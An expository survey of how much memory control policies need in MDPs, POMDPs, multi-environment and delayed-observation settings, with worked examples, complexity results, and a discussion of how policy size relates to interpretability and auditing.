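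These policies can be found efficiently even when they need large memory. For fixed windows, Gaba gives polynomial-time algorithms for both combinations, provided the window length isn't too large. The limit-sure algorithm removes every state from which the policy can't guarantee the low target, then checks whether the policy can reach the high target with probability one in the remaining states.

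This procedure also identifies promises that no policy can keep together. Suppose that on some possible run, which has probability zero, the robot gets stuck in the doorway forever and earns nothing. The robot must then stay out of the doorway to keep the sure promise, but must enter it to keep the other. It can easily keep either promise alone, but extra memory doesn't help it keep both.

### Goals that only unbounded memory can reach

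For other objectives, only a policy with unbounded memory can keep both promises. In one of Bruyère and colleagues' examples, an agent repeats a gamble that takes two steps per round. It wins 4 points with probability 9/10 and loses 4 otherwise, which averages 1.6 points per step. The agent can leave at any time, but then it loses 1 point per step forever. Its long-run average must stay above −1.5 on every run.

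An agent that never left could lose every round and average −2, so it must leave on runs that go badly enough. With finite memory, it has to leave after some fixed number of losses in a row, because otherwise it could go on losing forever. If it keeps playing, a losing streak of that length occurs with probability one, so every finite-memory policy that meets the floor eventually leaves and averages −1.

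An agent with an unbounded counter can track its exact total and leave the first time the total falls below zero. If the total never falls below zero, the long-run average is at least zero. If it does, the average is −1, which is above the floor. By the gambler's ruin formula, the probability that the total ever falls below zero is 1/9. On the other runs the agent plays forever and averages 1.6, so its overall average is about 1.3.

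The unbounded counter helps because the agent's lead tends to grow. With a lead of 4,000 points, the agent can safely lose hundreds of rounds in a row. A finite counter has a largest value, so it can't distinguish a lead of 4,000 points from one of 4 million, and a long enough losing streak brings the count down to zero even when the true lead is still large.

The gap can be as wide as possible when both promises are parity objectives, which concern what happens infinitely often. *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Randour and Raskin, 2017) explains that these objectives are harder to combine because a policy can make up for lost points later but may have no way to make up for breaking a parity objective infinitely often.

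Their opening example has the same structure as the following problem. A remote weather station transmits a reading every day, and each transmission gets through with probability one half. On any day, the station's controller can instead send a technician, who always brings back a reading. The controller must ensure that readings keep arriving forever on every run and that, with probability one, it sends the technician only finitely often.

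A controller with unbounded memory can keep both promises by working in rounds. In round i, it waits up to i days for a transmission, and if none gets through, it sends the technician the next day. Every round therefore produces a reading. The chance of needing the technician in round i is 1/2ⁱ. These chances add up to 1, so the controller sends the technician once on average over an endless run, and with probability one the visits eventually stop. If the length of each round is fixed in advance, a step counter and one bit are enough memory. The bit records whether a reading has arrived in the current round.

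A finite-memory controller must send the technician after some fixed number of failures in a row, because otherwise the readings could stop forever. With probability one, streaks of that many failures occur infinitely often, so the controller sends the technician infinitely often. Its chance of keeping the second promise is therefore zero, while the controller with unbounded memory keeps it with probability one.

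In practice, the difference may be hard to notice. A controller that sends the technician after 20 failures in a row needs only 21 memory states and sends the technician about once every 5,700 years.

Finite memory is sometimes enough when one promise is a parity objective. Berthon and colleagues prove this for policies that must satisfy the parity objective on every run and reach a certain set of states with a required probability. The policy only has to reach the set once, so it can stop trying after a fixed time and pursue only the parity objective.

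### When a finite controller can achieve the best value

The robot at the locked door can get arbitrarily close to a 100% chance of success but can't reach 100%. In other problems, a finite policy reaches the best possible value exactly. Yamauchi and Tei (2026), in *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*, study how to tell these cases apart and how much memory an exactly optimal policy needs. Their policies are deterministic, have finite memory and must meet a hard requirement on every run, even when an opponent controls some of the moves.

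The best value alone does not determine whether a policy with a finite number of attempts can achieve it. Suppose an opponent chooses whether the robot's door opens with probability one half on each attempt or opens every time. In the first case, N attempts guarantee that the door opens with probability 1 − 1/2ᴺ, which is always less than 1. In the second, one attempt guarantees probability 1. The best value is 1 in both cases, but a finite number of attempts achieves it only when the door always opens.

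Yamauchi and Tei's test first discards every move that lowers the best value still available. It then checks whether a finite policy can use the remaining moves to meet the hard requirement on every run and, with probability one, settle into a pattern whose reward is at least the best value of every state it keeps visiting. The robot with the coin fails this test because staying at its steady job forgoes the value that another attempt could bring, while trying forever breaks the hard requirement on some run.

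Deciding whether any finite policy achieves the optimum can be harder than deciding whether one meets a particular target. The results are for Streett conditions, which are lists of rules such as "if requests keep coming, replies must keep coming too". If no finite policy can meet a target the designer has named, such as a 90% chance of success, there is always a short proof of that. But there is in general no short proof that every finite policy falls short of the unknown optimum, unless NP and coNP, two complexity classes that most computer scientists believe to be different, are equal.

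If a finite policy does achieve the optimum, its memory has an upper bound. The bound covers a wide class of hard requirements and any reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on which states recur forever. Let n be the number of states from which a finite policy can keep the hard requirement. Yamauchi and Tei prove that the following number of memory states is enough:

2^(O(n log(n + 1))) × Q × (1 + log R)

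Each chance state in the MDP has a smallest common denominator for its probabilities, and Q is the product of these denominators. Multiplying any reward by R gives a whole number. The O hides a constant factor in the exponent.

For example, if ten chance states have probabilities in whole percentages, Q is at most 100¹⁰, which adds about 66 bits to the bound. Rewards affect the bound much less, because R appears only inside a logarithm. A single policy of this size meets the hard requirement from all n states and achieves the optimum from every starting state where a finite policy can.

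The policy achieves the optimum exactly, so the bound doesn't depend on how close to the optimum the designer wants to be. There is no such bound when no policy can achieve the optimum exactly. For example, the robot's retry counter keeps getting longer as the designer asks for results closer to the optimum.

Yamauchi and Tei also construct families of problems with as few as six relevant states in which the memory does grow in proportion to Q × (1 + log R). How fast the memory must grow with the number of states is still unknown.

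## Guarantees when the agent cannot see everything

A robot that must never fall down the stairs needs no memory if it can see which room it is in. If the landing and the hall look the same on its camera, that guarantee may require the robot to keep a record of the past to work out where it is.

### Partial observation and belief states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state. One observation, such as "a corridor with a door on the left", may fit several states. The policy can use only past observations and actions.

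A belief state, or belief, assigns each state a probability based on those observations and actions. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from the belief support, which lists the states that are still possible without their probabilities.

*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) gives an example with a deck of three cards, in which either card 1 or card 2 appears twice. The player can draw a card and shuffle it back as often as they like before guessing which card is the double. Suppose the odds are 3 to 1 that card 2 is the double. Drawing card 2 is twice as likely if it is the double, so that draw raises the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7. Drawing card 1 lowers them to 3 to 2, a probability of 3/5.

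The belief contains everything in the history that helps predict what happens next, so adding it to the state turns a POMDP into an ordinary MDP, though often one with infinitely many states. Researchers have found belief-like quantities inside trained neural networks.

In the card game, the player's belief depends only on how many more times one card has been drawn than the other. A player can count this lead and guess that the leading card is the double once the lead reaches k. The guess is right with probability 2ᵏ/(2ᵏ + 1) by the gambler's ruin formula, whichever card is the double. A lead of 7 gives a 99.2% chance of being right and takes 15 memory states, while a lead of 20 gives 99.9999% and takes 41. No policy reaches 100%, because the wrong card may be ahead after any number of draws.

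### Memory in place of a sensor

*Sensor Synthesis for POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Topcu, 2017) describes an agent in a row of three cells. It starts on the left and must grab a treasure on the right. It loses if it hits a wall or tries to grab the treasure anywhere else. If all three cells look alike, the agent has to count its moves, which takes three memory states: move right, move right, grab.

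If the right-hand cell looks different, the agent can move right until it sees that cell. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Topcu count two memory states for this policy because the action in their machines depends only on the memory state, which has to store the latest observation. A machine that also reads the observation when it acts, like the patrol robot's, needs only one memory state, so it is memoryless.

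The patrol robot could see where it was but still needed one bit of memory, because its mission depended on where it had been. The treasure hunter's task depends only on its current position, and it has to remember its moves because it can't see that position. A position sensor would remove the treasure hunter's need for memory but not the patrol robot's. Some agents need memory for both reasons, such as an inspection robot that has to track its radiation dose and work out which room it is in.

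### One policy for several possible environments

Sometimes the agent can see its state but doesn't know which rules govern the environment. A multiple-environment MDP models this situation as a finite set of MDPs that share states and actions but differ in their transition probabilities. The agent isn't told which MDP it is in, so a single policy has to meet the guarantee in all of them.

*Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) studies policies that must reach a target with probability one in every environment. One test problem is crossing a grid with a hole in an unknown place. An agent that knows which environment it is in needs no memory, but otherwise the number of memory states it needs can grow exponentially with the number of environments.

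Their proof uses a family of problems with 2n environments. We can think of it as a technician facing a machine that has one of 2n possible faults. The machine first runs n tests, each of which gives the result A or B:

- Test 1 always gives A if the machine has fault 1, and always gives B if it has fault 2. With any other fault, the result is a fair coin toss.
- Test 2 does the same for faults 3 and 4, test 3 for faults 5 and 6, and so on.

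The technician then has n attempts at a repair. Each repair fixes one particular fault and has no effect on the others. If all n attempts fail, the machine is lost.

Result A in test 1 rules out fault 2, and result B rules out fault 1. The tests therefore leave exactly n possible faults, one from each pair, and the technician has just enough attempts to try them all. With two tests, for example, results A and then B leave faults 1 and 4.

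If the technician has fewer than 2ⁿ memory states, two of the 2ⁿ possible lists of test results must lead to the same state. The technician then chooses the same repairs after both lists, or chooses with the same probabilities, because a failed repair looks the same in either case.

Suppose there are two tests and the technician confuses the results AA and AB. AA leaves faults 1 and 3, while AB leaves faults 1 and 4. Two repairs can't cover all three faults, so for at least one of them the technician has some chance of losing the machine. The same happens with any two lists, because each leaves a different set of n faults, and together the two sets contain more faults than the technician has attempts.

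For n = 10, the problem has 20 environments and 43 states, and every policy that meets the guarantee has at least 1,024 memory states, which is only ten bits, one for each test result. More generally, an agent that must reach a target with probability one never needs more than one bit per environment, to record whether that environment is still possible.

The ten bits are necessary only because the repair has to succeed with probability one. A technician with no memory can toss a coin before each repair to choose between the two faults in the next pair, which gives a 50% chance of success whatever the fault. No memoryless policy can guarantee a higher chance, because ten repairs cover only half of the 20 faults. Remembering nine of the results ensures success for 18 of the faults, but the chance for the other two is still 50%.

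The order of events matters too. If the technician could attempt a repair after each test, while the result was still on display, they would need no memory. Anyone with a log of the test results can also reconstruct all ten bits. Related theorems show that learned agents must also tell environments apart to succeed in all of them.

Van der Vegt and colleagues built software that finds such policies. Its breadth-first versions took about 40 seconds on the problem with 20 environments, but with 24 they ran out of memory (32 gigabytes). A more ordinary problem, crossing a road with a car in one of 99 possible starting positions, took about six seconds, even though it had 4,000 states. The repair problem is a worst case, and many practical problems may need far less memory.

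The list of possible environments isn't always the smallest sufficient record either. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a 52-card deck is missing one card. The player can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, then must name the missing card. With probability one, the other 51 cards all turn up eventually, so the player can wait until they have seen them all and then name the missing one.

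Recording which cards have turned up takes 52 bits, but 11 are enough to identify the missing card. The player can number the cards and start with card 1 as the suspect, then wait for cards 2, 3, 4 and so on to turn up in that order. If the suspect turns up, the next card becomes the suspect and the player starts waiting for the cards after it. Once the player has seen card 52 in this way, the suspect is the only card that can be missing. This method uses about 1,400 memory states, which fit in 11 bits.

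### Long-run averages under partial observation

In a multiple-environment MDP, the hidden fact is which environment the agent is in. This never changes, so an environment the agent has ruled out stays ruled out. The hidden state of a general POMDP keeps changing, so an agent that knows the current state may lose track of it later.

Chatterjee and Chmelík (2014), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, study long-run averages in POMDPs where each step earns between 0 and 1. The strictest target is an average of exactly 1. If any finite-memory policy achieves it with probability one, then so does a policy with at most this many memory states, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions:

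2^(3S + A)

With ten states and three actions, the bound is 2³³ memory states, or 33 bits. Some problems do require an exponential number of memory states. An agent that can observe everything needs no memory to meet the same target.

An agent sometimes needs to remember more than its belief support, the set of states it could currently be in. Chatterjee and Chmelík give a seven-state example in which some finite-memory policy meets the target with probability one, but no policy that remembers only the belief support does.

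For most other long-run targets, it is undecidable whether a suitable policy exists: no algorithm can answer correctly for every POMDP, however much time and computing power it has.

| Guarantee | Finite-memory policies | Policies with unbounded memory |
|---|---|---|
| An average of exactly 1, with probability one | Decidable in exponential time | Undecidable |
| An average above some target below 1, with probability one | Undecidable | Undecidable |
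| Either of these averages, with at least a stated probability below one | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The second row implies that no formula can calculate, from the POMDP and the target, a number of memory states that is always enough. For any given number of memory states, an algorithm can determine whether some policy of that size meets the target. If such a formula existed, an algorithm could test policies up to the calculated size and settle the question in the second row, which is impossible. The worst-case memory requirement therefore grows faster than any function that a computer can calculate.

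The stricter target of exactly 1 does have such a formula. As with the window objectives, the stricter guarantee has a smaller worst case because it excludes the POMDPs that need the most memory. In those POMDPs, no finite-memory policy can average 1.

### What a designer can still certify

A designer can still certify a particular controller despite undecidability. Once the designer fixes a finite-memory policy, the POMDP and the policy together form a finite Markov chain, which is a random process with no choices left. Each of its states pairs a state of the POMDP with a memory state. Standard algorithms can then calculate whether the controller meets its target. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Topcu note that checking whether it reaches a goal with probability one takes polynomial time.

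The size of the chain depends on the controller's memory, though. With ten states, ten bits of memory give 10,240 pairs, and 33 bits give about 86 billion.

The designer can't always get proof that no controller will work. A program that tries every memory size in turn will eventually find a finite-memory controller if one exists, but otherwise it may run forever. After a year without success, the designer still wouldn't know whether to allow more memory, buy better sensors or lower the target.

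These limits apply to endless tasks and to POMDPs in general. If a task has a fixed number of steps, the question is decidable, though often very hard. It is also decidable for some endless tasks in which, with probability one, the agent learns its exact state infinitely often. Belly and colleagues, who study POMDPs with this property, attribute the undecidability to information loss that builds up over time. In the decidable cases, the agent only has to remember the belief support, so one bit per state is enough.

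### Acting on old information

A sensor may show the exact state, but late. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues, 2023) mentions cars that exchange information over a channel with limited bandwidth, and computer vision systems that take time to locate obstacles. By the time a reading arrives, the agent's own recent actions may have changed the state, so the agent has to remember those actions to work out what the current state might be.

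Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*, give a small example, which we can think of as a remote-controlled cart on a track with a junction and two sidings. At each step, the controller sends the command "east" or "west":

- At the junction, the command sends the cart to the siding of that name.
- In the east siding, "west" wrecks the cart. "East" is safe, and the cart then rolls to either the junction or the west siding.
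- In the west siding, "east" wrecks the cart. "West" is safe, and the cart then rolls to either the junction or the east siding.

The controller can't influence where the cart rolls, and it must avoid a wreck on every run. If it can see which siding the cart is in now, it needs no memory, because the safe command is that siding's name. Now suppose it can see only where the cart was one step earlier.

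| Where the cart was one step ago | Where it may be now | Safe command |
|---|---|---|
| East siding | Junction or west siding | West |
| West siding | Junction or east siding | East |
| Junction | The siding named in the last command | Repeat the last command |

The last row requires one bit of memory. Suppose a controller without memory always sends "east" after seeing the junction. If the cart rolls from the east siding to the junction, the controller still sees the east siding and sends "west", which takes the cart to the west siding. The controller then sees the junction and sends "east", which wrecks the cart. Always sending "west" fails in the same way when the cart rolls from the west siding, and choosing at random risks a wreck each time.

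In general, if any policy can stay safe, the controller can do so by remembering every command whose effect it hasn't yet seen. With A possible commands and a delay of d steps, that takes Aᵈ memory states. With four commands, a delay of five steps takes 1,024 memory states, or ten bits, and a delay of 50 steps takes 100 bits. Chen and colleagues argue that nested versions of the cart example make exponential growth unavoidable in the worst case. But Cano Córdoba (2025) points out in *Towards Responsible AI* that some problems need only a shorter record, or none.

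If the delay is too long, no amount of memory helps. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, one player calls heads or tails and a second player must repeat the call on the next move. This is trivial without a delay, but with any delay no policy can guarantee success, because the second player cannot work out the latest call from its own past moves.

The limit can also be much higher. *Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023) constructs games whose size grows in proportion to n, in which the controller can stay safe with a delay of 2ⁿ moves but not 2ⁿ + 2, counting both the controller's moves and its environment's. For n = 10, the controller can tolerate a delay of 1,024 moves but not 1,026.

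### When better sensors remove the need

Designers can often add a sensor instead of memory. In the repair problem with 20 faults, a label naming the fault takes five bits and replaces ten bits of memory, because the technician can make the right repair at once. The cart's controller needs no memory if its picture is up to date.

The sensors don't have to show everything. In a grid example from *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026), an agent that can always see its position reaches the goal in an average of 2.25 steps, and an agent with a few well-placed sensors can match that average. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Topcu likewise reduced the number of distinct observations in three standard test problems without giving the policies more memory.

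Choosing an agent's sensors can be as hard as choosing its policy. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) proves that it is undecidable in general whether a limited number of observations is enough to reach a given performance level. The problem becomes decidable if the designer considers only certain simple kinds of policy.

A sensor that works only some of the time reduces the memory an agent needs but may not eliminate the need for it. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study sensors that show either the exact state or nothing. For a task with a fixed number of steps, some optimal policy needs only the last state observed, when it was observed, and the current step number. With 100 states and 1,000 steps, storing these takes at most 27 bits. The agent doesn't have to store its actions since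 the last reading because its policy is deterministic, so it can work them out again.

Finding that policy is still NP-hard even if the sensor works half the time, because the agent may go through the whole task without any reading. Waiting for a reading can also take a very long time. Belly and colleagues describe a POMDP with n + 2 states in which the agent can't learn its exact state before step 2ⁿ − 1, which is more than a million steps with 22 states.

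Knowing the probability of each environment doesn't help an agent whose guarantee must hold with probability one. Bordais and Raskin show that a policy succeeds with probability one on average across the possible environments exactly when it does so in each of them. The same policies therefore qualify whether or not the agent knows these probabilities, so the required memory is the same.

In some problems, nobody can supply the missing fact. The fault may be undiagnosed, or the fact may be someone else's password, an example van der Vegt and colleagues give. A network delay may also be impossible to remove.

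## What counts as a simple policy

When no sensor can supply a fact the policy needs, the policy has to keep a record, and theorists measure the size of that record in memory states. A policy with a million memory states can still be easy for anyone to understand. For example, a counter that runs up to a million has about that many.

### Four measures of size

Someone who has to approve a policy might care about any of these:

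- the number of memory states;
- the number of bits needed to store the current memory state;
- the length of the shortest description that a person could read;
- the work of checking that the policy meets its guarantee.

The table compares four policies in an environment with 10,000 states. Two use counters and follow a short rule, such as "work until the count reaches its maximum, then return to base". The other two have arbitrary action tables, in which no row helps predict the next.

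| Policy | Memory states | Bits | Shortest readable description | Combinations to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary table, no memory | 1 | 0 | Up to 10,000 rows | 10,000 |
| Arbitrary table, eight memory states | 8 | 3 | Up to 80,000 rows | 80,000 |
| Counter from 0 to 1,000 | 1,001 | 10 | One line | About 10 million |
| Counter from 0 to 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 20 | One line | About 10 billion |

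The policy with eight memory states may have no short explanation. If there are four actions, each row of its table takes two bits, so the table takes 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. There are 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ such tables and far fewer short descriptions. In any given language, fewer than one table in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the table.

The counters are easier to explain but take more work to check. To calculate exactly how a policy behaves, a computer pairs every environment state with every memory state. With 10,000 environment states and a counter from 0 to 1,000, that makes 10,010,000 pairs. Checking one pair per second without stopping would take a person almost four months.

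A general argument can sometimes replace this work. For example, a robot can never exceed its budget if it always has an action that is certain to keep its running cost within budget and only takes such actions. That argument covers all 10 million pairs, but it doesn't show how often the robot reaches its goal, which still requires the full calculation. With an arbitrary table, however, someone has to check every row the robot could use.

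### Randour's objection to counting memory states

Randour argues that the field's idea of simplicity is partly a side effect of writing policies as Mealy machines. One of his examples is like a robot that has to charge its battery for N steps before every trip. An engineer would use a counter for this, but a Mealy machine has no numbers or arithmetic, only a list of separate states, so it needs N + 1 memory states.

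Counting memory states can also make a complicated policy look simple, because every memoryless policy has exactly one memory state, whatever its action table looks like. Suppose a robot has to reach the centre of a square grid with coordinates from −1,000 to 1,000. Its policy could be written as a table with about 4 million entries, or as a few rules that do the same job: go west if east of the centre, go east if west of it, and otherwise do the same for north and south. The rules work on a grid of any size, even an infinite one. By the usual measure, though, the rule-based policy is no simpler than one with 4 million arbitrary entries.

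The count also depends on small details of the machine, such as whether it has to store its latest observation, as the treasure hunter's did.

Ajdarów, Main and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time*, prove how large the gap between memory states and readable length can be. Their example works like a robot that climbs down a shaft for a random number of rungs and then has to climb back up. On the last rung it must open a hatch instead of climbing. The policy has two rules:

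- with two or more rungs left, climb;
- with one rung left, open the hatch.

If the robot can't read its depth, a Mealy machine for a shaft of a million rungs needs a million memory states. On the way up, every rung looks the same, so each memory state always leads to the same next one. A machine with too few memory states would therefore enter a loop before the robot reached the top. The memory state that opens the hatch would be part of that loop, so the robot would have tried to open the hatch lower down. If the shaft has no maximum depth, no finite machine is enough, but the policy still has only two rules.

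Rules that divide a counter's values into a few ranges aren't always optimal when the counter has no upper limit, but they can come arbitrarily close. They also make the design problem easier. For one of the goals that Ajdarów and colleagues study, nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide if a good enough policy exists, but an algorithm can decide this if the designer limits the number and size of the ranges.

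A short policy can still be hard to check. Adding one digit to the counter's limit multiplies the number of possible values by ten, so Ajdarów and colleagues combine many steps into one instead of listing every value. The probabilities of these combined steps can have an enormous number of digits or be irrational. Their methods need only a moderate amount of computer memory, but no known method is guaranteed to be fast. They show that checking such a policy is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given number, a problem with no known efficient algorithm.

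### Decision trees, programs and networks

Azeem and colleagues point out that a drawing of a machine with three memory states leaves out most of the policy, which makes it look easy to understand. Each memory state has one table of actions and another of conditions for switching to a different memory state. In a test problem called Avoid, one controller with three memory states had 634 rows of actions and 240,418 rows of switching conditions. A controller for a smaller version of the problem had nine memory states but only about half as many switching rows.

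Azeem and colleagues replace these tables with decision trees, which reproduce the original policy exactly. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the way north clear?", that ends in an action or a new memory state. For the three-state controller, the trees reduced the switching conditions from 240,418 rows to 7,927 nodes, and a further simplification brought that down to 6,135, which is still more than most people would read.

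Smaller controllers became readable. In one case study, a rover has to cross a six-by-six grid without running out of fuel. The tables for its policy had 605 rows. From the trees, Azeem and colleagues could write the start of the policy in plain English: go south, then east, then north to the wall, then west to the wall, and repeat. They still had to work out that the rover was driving in circles so that it could return to refuel until it found a second fuel station. They judged the explanation by whether it gave them an "aha" moment, a test they acknowledge is subjective.

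Decision trees often repeat the same questions in several branches. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) uses diagrams whose branches can share those questions, which can make the policy smaller.

Policies can also be programs. Randour considers programs easy to understand because they resemble ordinary code, but notes that they depend heavily on how the designer described the problem. In his view, neural networks perform well but are hard to interpret and verify. The number of memory states is a poor measure of their simplicity. A network that carries 64 numbers of 32 bits each from one step to the next has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible memory states, even if it only uses them to store which room the agent left last. Researchers can sometimes extract a much smaller machine from such a network.

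### Testing whether people understand a policy

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) reports that user studies have generally found decision trees easier to understand than formulas or neural networks. But a person can find a compact network easier to read than a very deep tree. Readability also depends on whether the person wants to follow one decision or the whole policy. A single decision uses only one path through a tree, so it can be quick to follow even if the whole tree would take days to read.

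Kohler and colleagues measure these two kinds of difficulty without human volunteers. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action to estimate the effort of following one decision, and the policy's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. They first rewrite every policy as a plain sequence of simple operations. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same scores even when their sizes differed greatly. Across roughly 40,000 policies for simple control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games, no type of policy had the best balance of readability and performance on every task.

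One of the rewritten policies controls a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It calculates three scores from the car's position and speed and takes the action with the highest score. The policy contains only nine numbers, so anyone with a calculator can predict its next action. Near the bottom of the valley, it roughly amounts to pushing the way the car is already rolling, but the reader has to work that out from the numbers.

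In studies with volunteers, the task is usually to predict what a policy will do. Among the 231 participants in *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), those given a tree or a program did significantly better than those given a text description. Participants with more computing experience leaned more towards trees and programs. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar test with 15 people, who also had to predict the choices of a small neural network. The researchers simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic less frustrating.

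Asking for opinions is less informative. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asked 19 AI experts which of four policies was most interpretable, but told them they didn't have to read the policies carefully.

Even a short and precise text can mislead its readers. In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann gave 62 people sets of rules in a formal language called signal temporal logic. Participants judged whether the rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag, and on average they got 45% right. They tended to approve the rules, so they did better on valid sets than on invalid ones. An overseer with the same bias would tend to miss invalid rules, the ones it is most important to catch. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) raises the same concern about linear temporal logic, another formal language, because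 software will enforce what users have written even if they misunderstand it.

### When random choices can replace memory

Designers can sometimes make a policy smaller by letting it choose at random, as the patrol robot does with its coin. *Strategy Synthesis for Multi-dimensional Quantitative Objectives* sets out when this works for parity objectives, long-run averages and energy levels that must never fall below zero.

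| Goal | Agent acting alone | Agent facing an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Several energy levels, or energy with parity | No | No |
| Several long-run averages, with or without parity | Yes | No |
| One long-run average with parity | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that a memoryless policy with random choices can always replace a deterministic policy with finite memory. The new policy meets the goal with probability one instead of on every run.

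For an agent acting alone, the replacement works like the forgetful copy that meets an average budget. If the environment has no randomness, a deterministic policy with finite memory eventually repeats a cycle. In each state, the copy picks actions at random with the same frequencies as in that cycle, so the long-run averages stay the same.

In one of the paper's examples, a machine must keep returning for inspection, like the earlier one, but each inspection takes two hours and loses it 2 points in total. If the machine runs for eight hours between inspections, it averages 0.6 points per hour and needs nine memory states to keep count. A memoryless machine can match that average by going for inspection with probability 1/9 each hour, but about one in 360 of the gaps between its inspections lasts 50 hours or more.

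Copying frequencies fails against an opponent who can change them. Suppose two pumps must do equal amounts of work in the long run. Each day, the opponent chooses which pump works the first shift and the agent chooses which works the second. An agent that remembers the opponent's choice can always use the other pump. If the agent tosses a fair coin instead, the opponent can give every first shift to pump A, which then does three quarters of the work. A biased coin doesn't help, because the opponent can always choose the pump that the coin makes more likely.

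Memory can't always replace random choices either. If an agent must give each of two applicants a 50% chance of a single place, and nothing else in its surroundings is random, it has to toss a coin.

*Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* works out exactly how much memory random choices save in the worst case, for goals that depend only on which kinds of state keep recurring. In one example, random choices reduce the required memory from four states to two. But for every such goal, either the agent or its opponent saves no memory in the worst case.

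### Auditing a policy that chooses at random

A memoryless policy with random choices gives a computer less to check. In an environment with 10,000 states, the computer has to consider only 10,000 situations, compared with 10 million for a policy that uses a counter up to 1,000. An auditor can also read the whole memoryless policy as a single list of probabilities.

It is harder to tell from a log whether the agent followed that list. With a deterministic policy, a single logged violation is enough to prove that the agent broke its rule. But if the machine that should go for inspection with probability 1/9 hasn't gone for 50 hours, the cause may be a fault or just chance. Estimating its true probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,800 logged decisions.

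The reasons for a random choice can be unclear too. Azeem and colleagues studied a controller for treating heart disease that sometimes chose randomly between procedures. They could take a higher probability as a hint about which treatment was better, but they found these parts of the policy hard to interpret and thought a human should make the final decision.

Logging the random numbers makes every run reproducible. But software usually generates them with a deterministic procedure that has its own memory, so the program running a memoryless policy usually has memory too. Python's standard generator stores about 20,000 bits, while the inspection machine needed only four bits to count its hours.

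It also matters when the policy makes its random choices. A device might pick a random network address once, when it starts, or make a random choice at every step. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, show that these methods aren't interchangeable when memory is finite. A policy that tosses a coin at every step needs only one memory state, but no finite-memory policy that makes random choices only at the start can reproduce it.

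Random choices about memory can create hidden state even in a tiny policy. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (Cristau, David and Horn, 2010) discusses a game in which one child has a single snowball and another is waiting to run home. The runner loses by running at the moment of the throw, or by never running while the thrower keeps the snowball. The thrower wants to ensure that the runner can't win with probability one.

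If the thrower makes random choices only about when to throw, she needs unbounded memory, because her chance of throwing has to keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. If she can also choose her starting memory state at random, she needs only two states. In one she never throws, and in the other she throws with probability one half at every step. This one-bit policy has hidden state, because until she throws, an observer with a complete log of the game and her full set of rules still can't be sure which memory state she is in. With unbounded memory, she can instead follow a fixed schedule of probabilities, which involves no hidden state because anyone who has the schedule and counts the steps knows her exact chance of throwing next.

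Policies that randomise their memory are also harder to evaluate. Cristau and colleagues note that even in simple safety games, no algorithm can always calculate how well such a policy will do against an opponent, or even decide whether it has any chance of success.

### Memory size as a sign of opacity

The best reason to care about memory size is that it limits how much a policy could be hiding. A policy with three bits of memory can carry at most three bits of information about the past into its next decision, however unreadable its table is, so it can't keep a list of its overseer's last hundred instructions. Someone who knows only that a policy has 20 bits of memory can't tell whether it is counting to a million or storing 20 unrelated facts about its overseer. Memory size also limits the length of the table, so a policy with few memory states in a small environment is always short enough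 to read.

But a policy may hide less than its limit allows. Most memory requirements in the literature are for quantities with plain names, such as the radiation absorbed so far, the number of failed attempts or the hours since the last crossing. Even the repair technician with 1,024 memory states remembers only ten test results. A designer who needs one of these records can store it in a labelled counter and document it.

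This may partly reflect which examples researchers choose. To prove that a task needs a certain amount of memory, they usually build a task simple enough to analyse, and the record it requires tends to be simple too. A controller found by a software search need not be simple. For example, the one with three memory states has 240,418 switching rows.

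## What competent agents must remember: the theorems

Most of the lower bounds so far apply to policies that fully meet a guarantee, in problems simple enough to analyse by hand. A trained neural network usually performs well but not perfectly, and it has no explicit list of memory states. Selection theorems show what an agent must contain, whatever its design, given how well it performs. They usually measure performance by regret, the gap between the best policy's performance and the agent's.

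### World models without memory

The good regulator theorem is an early result of this type. Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded in *Every Good Regulator of a System* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. A thermostat that responds to changes in the outside temperature is a typical regulator.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the good regulator theorem shows only, under strong assumptions, that the regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. A regulator that does the same thing in every state would then count as a model. The researcher John Wentworth, quoted in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, complained of a "misleading title and summary". The theorem also leaves out memory, because its regulator responds only to the present state.

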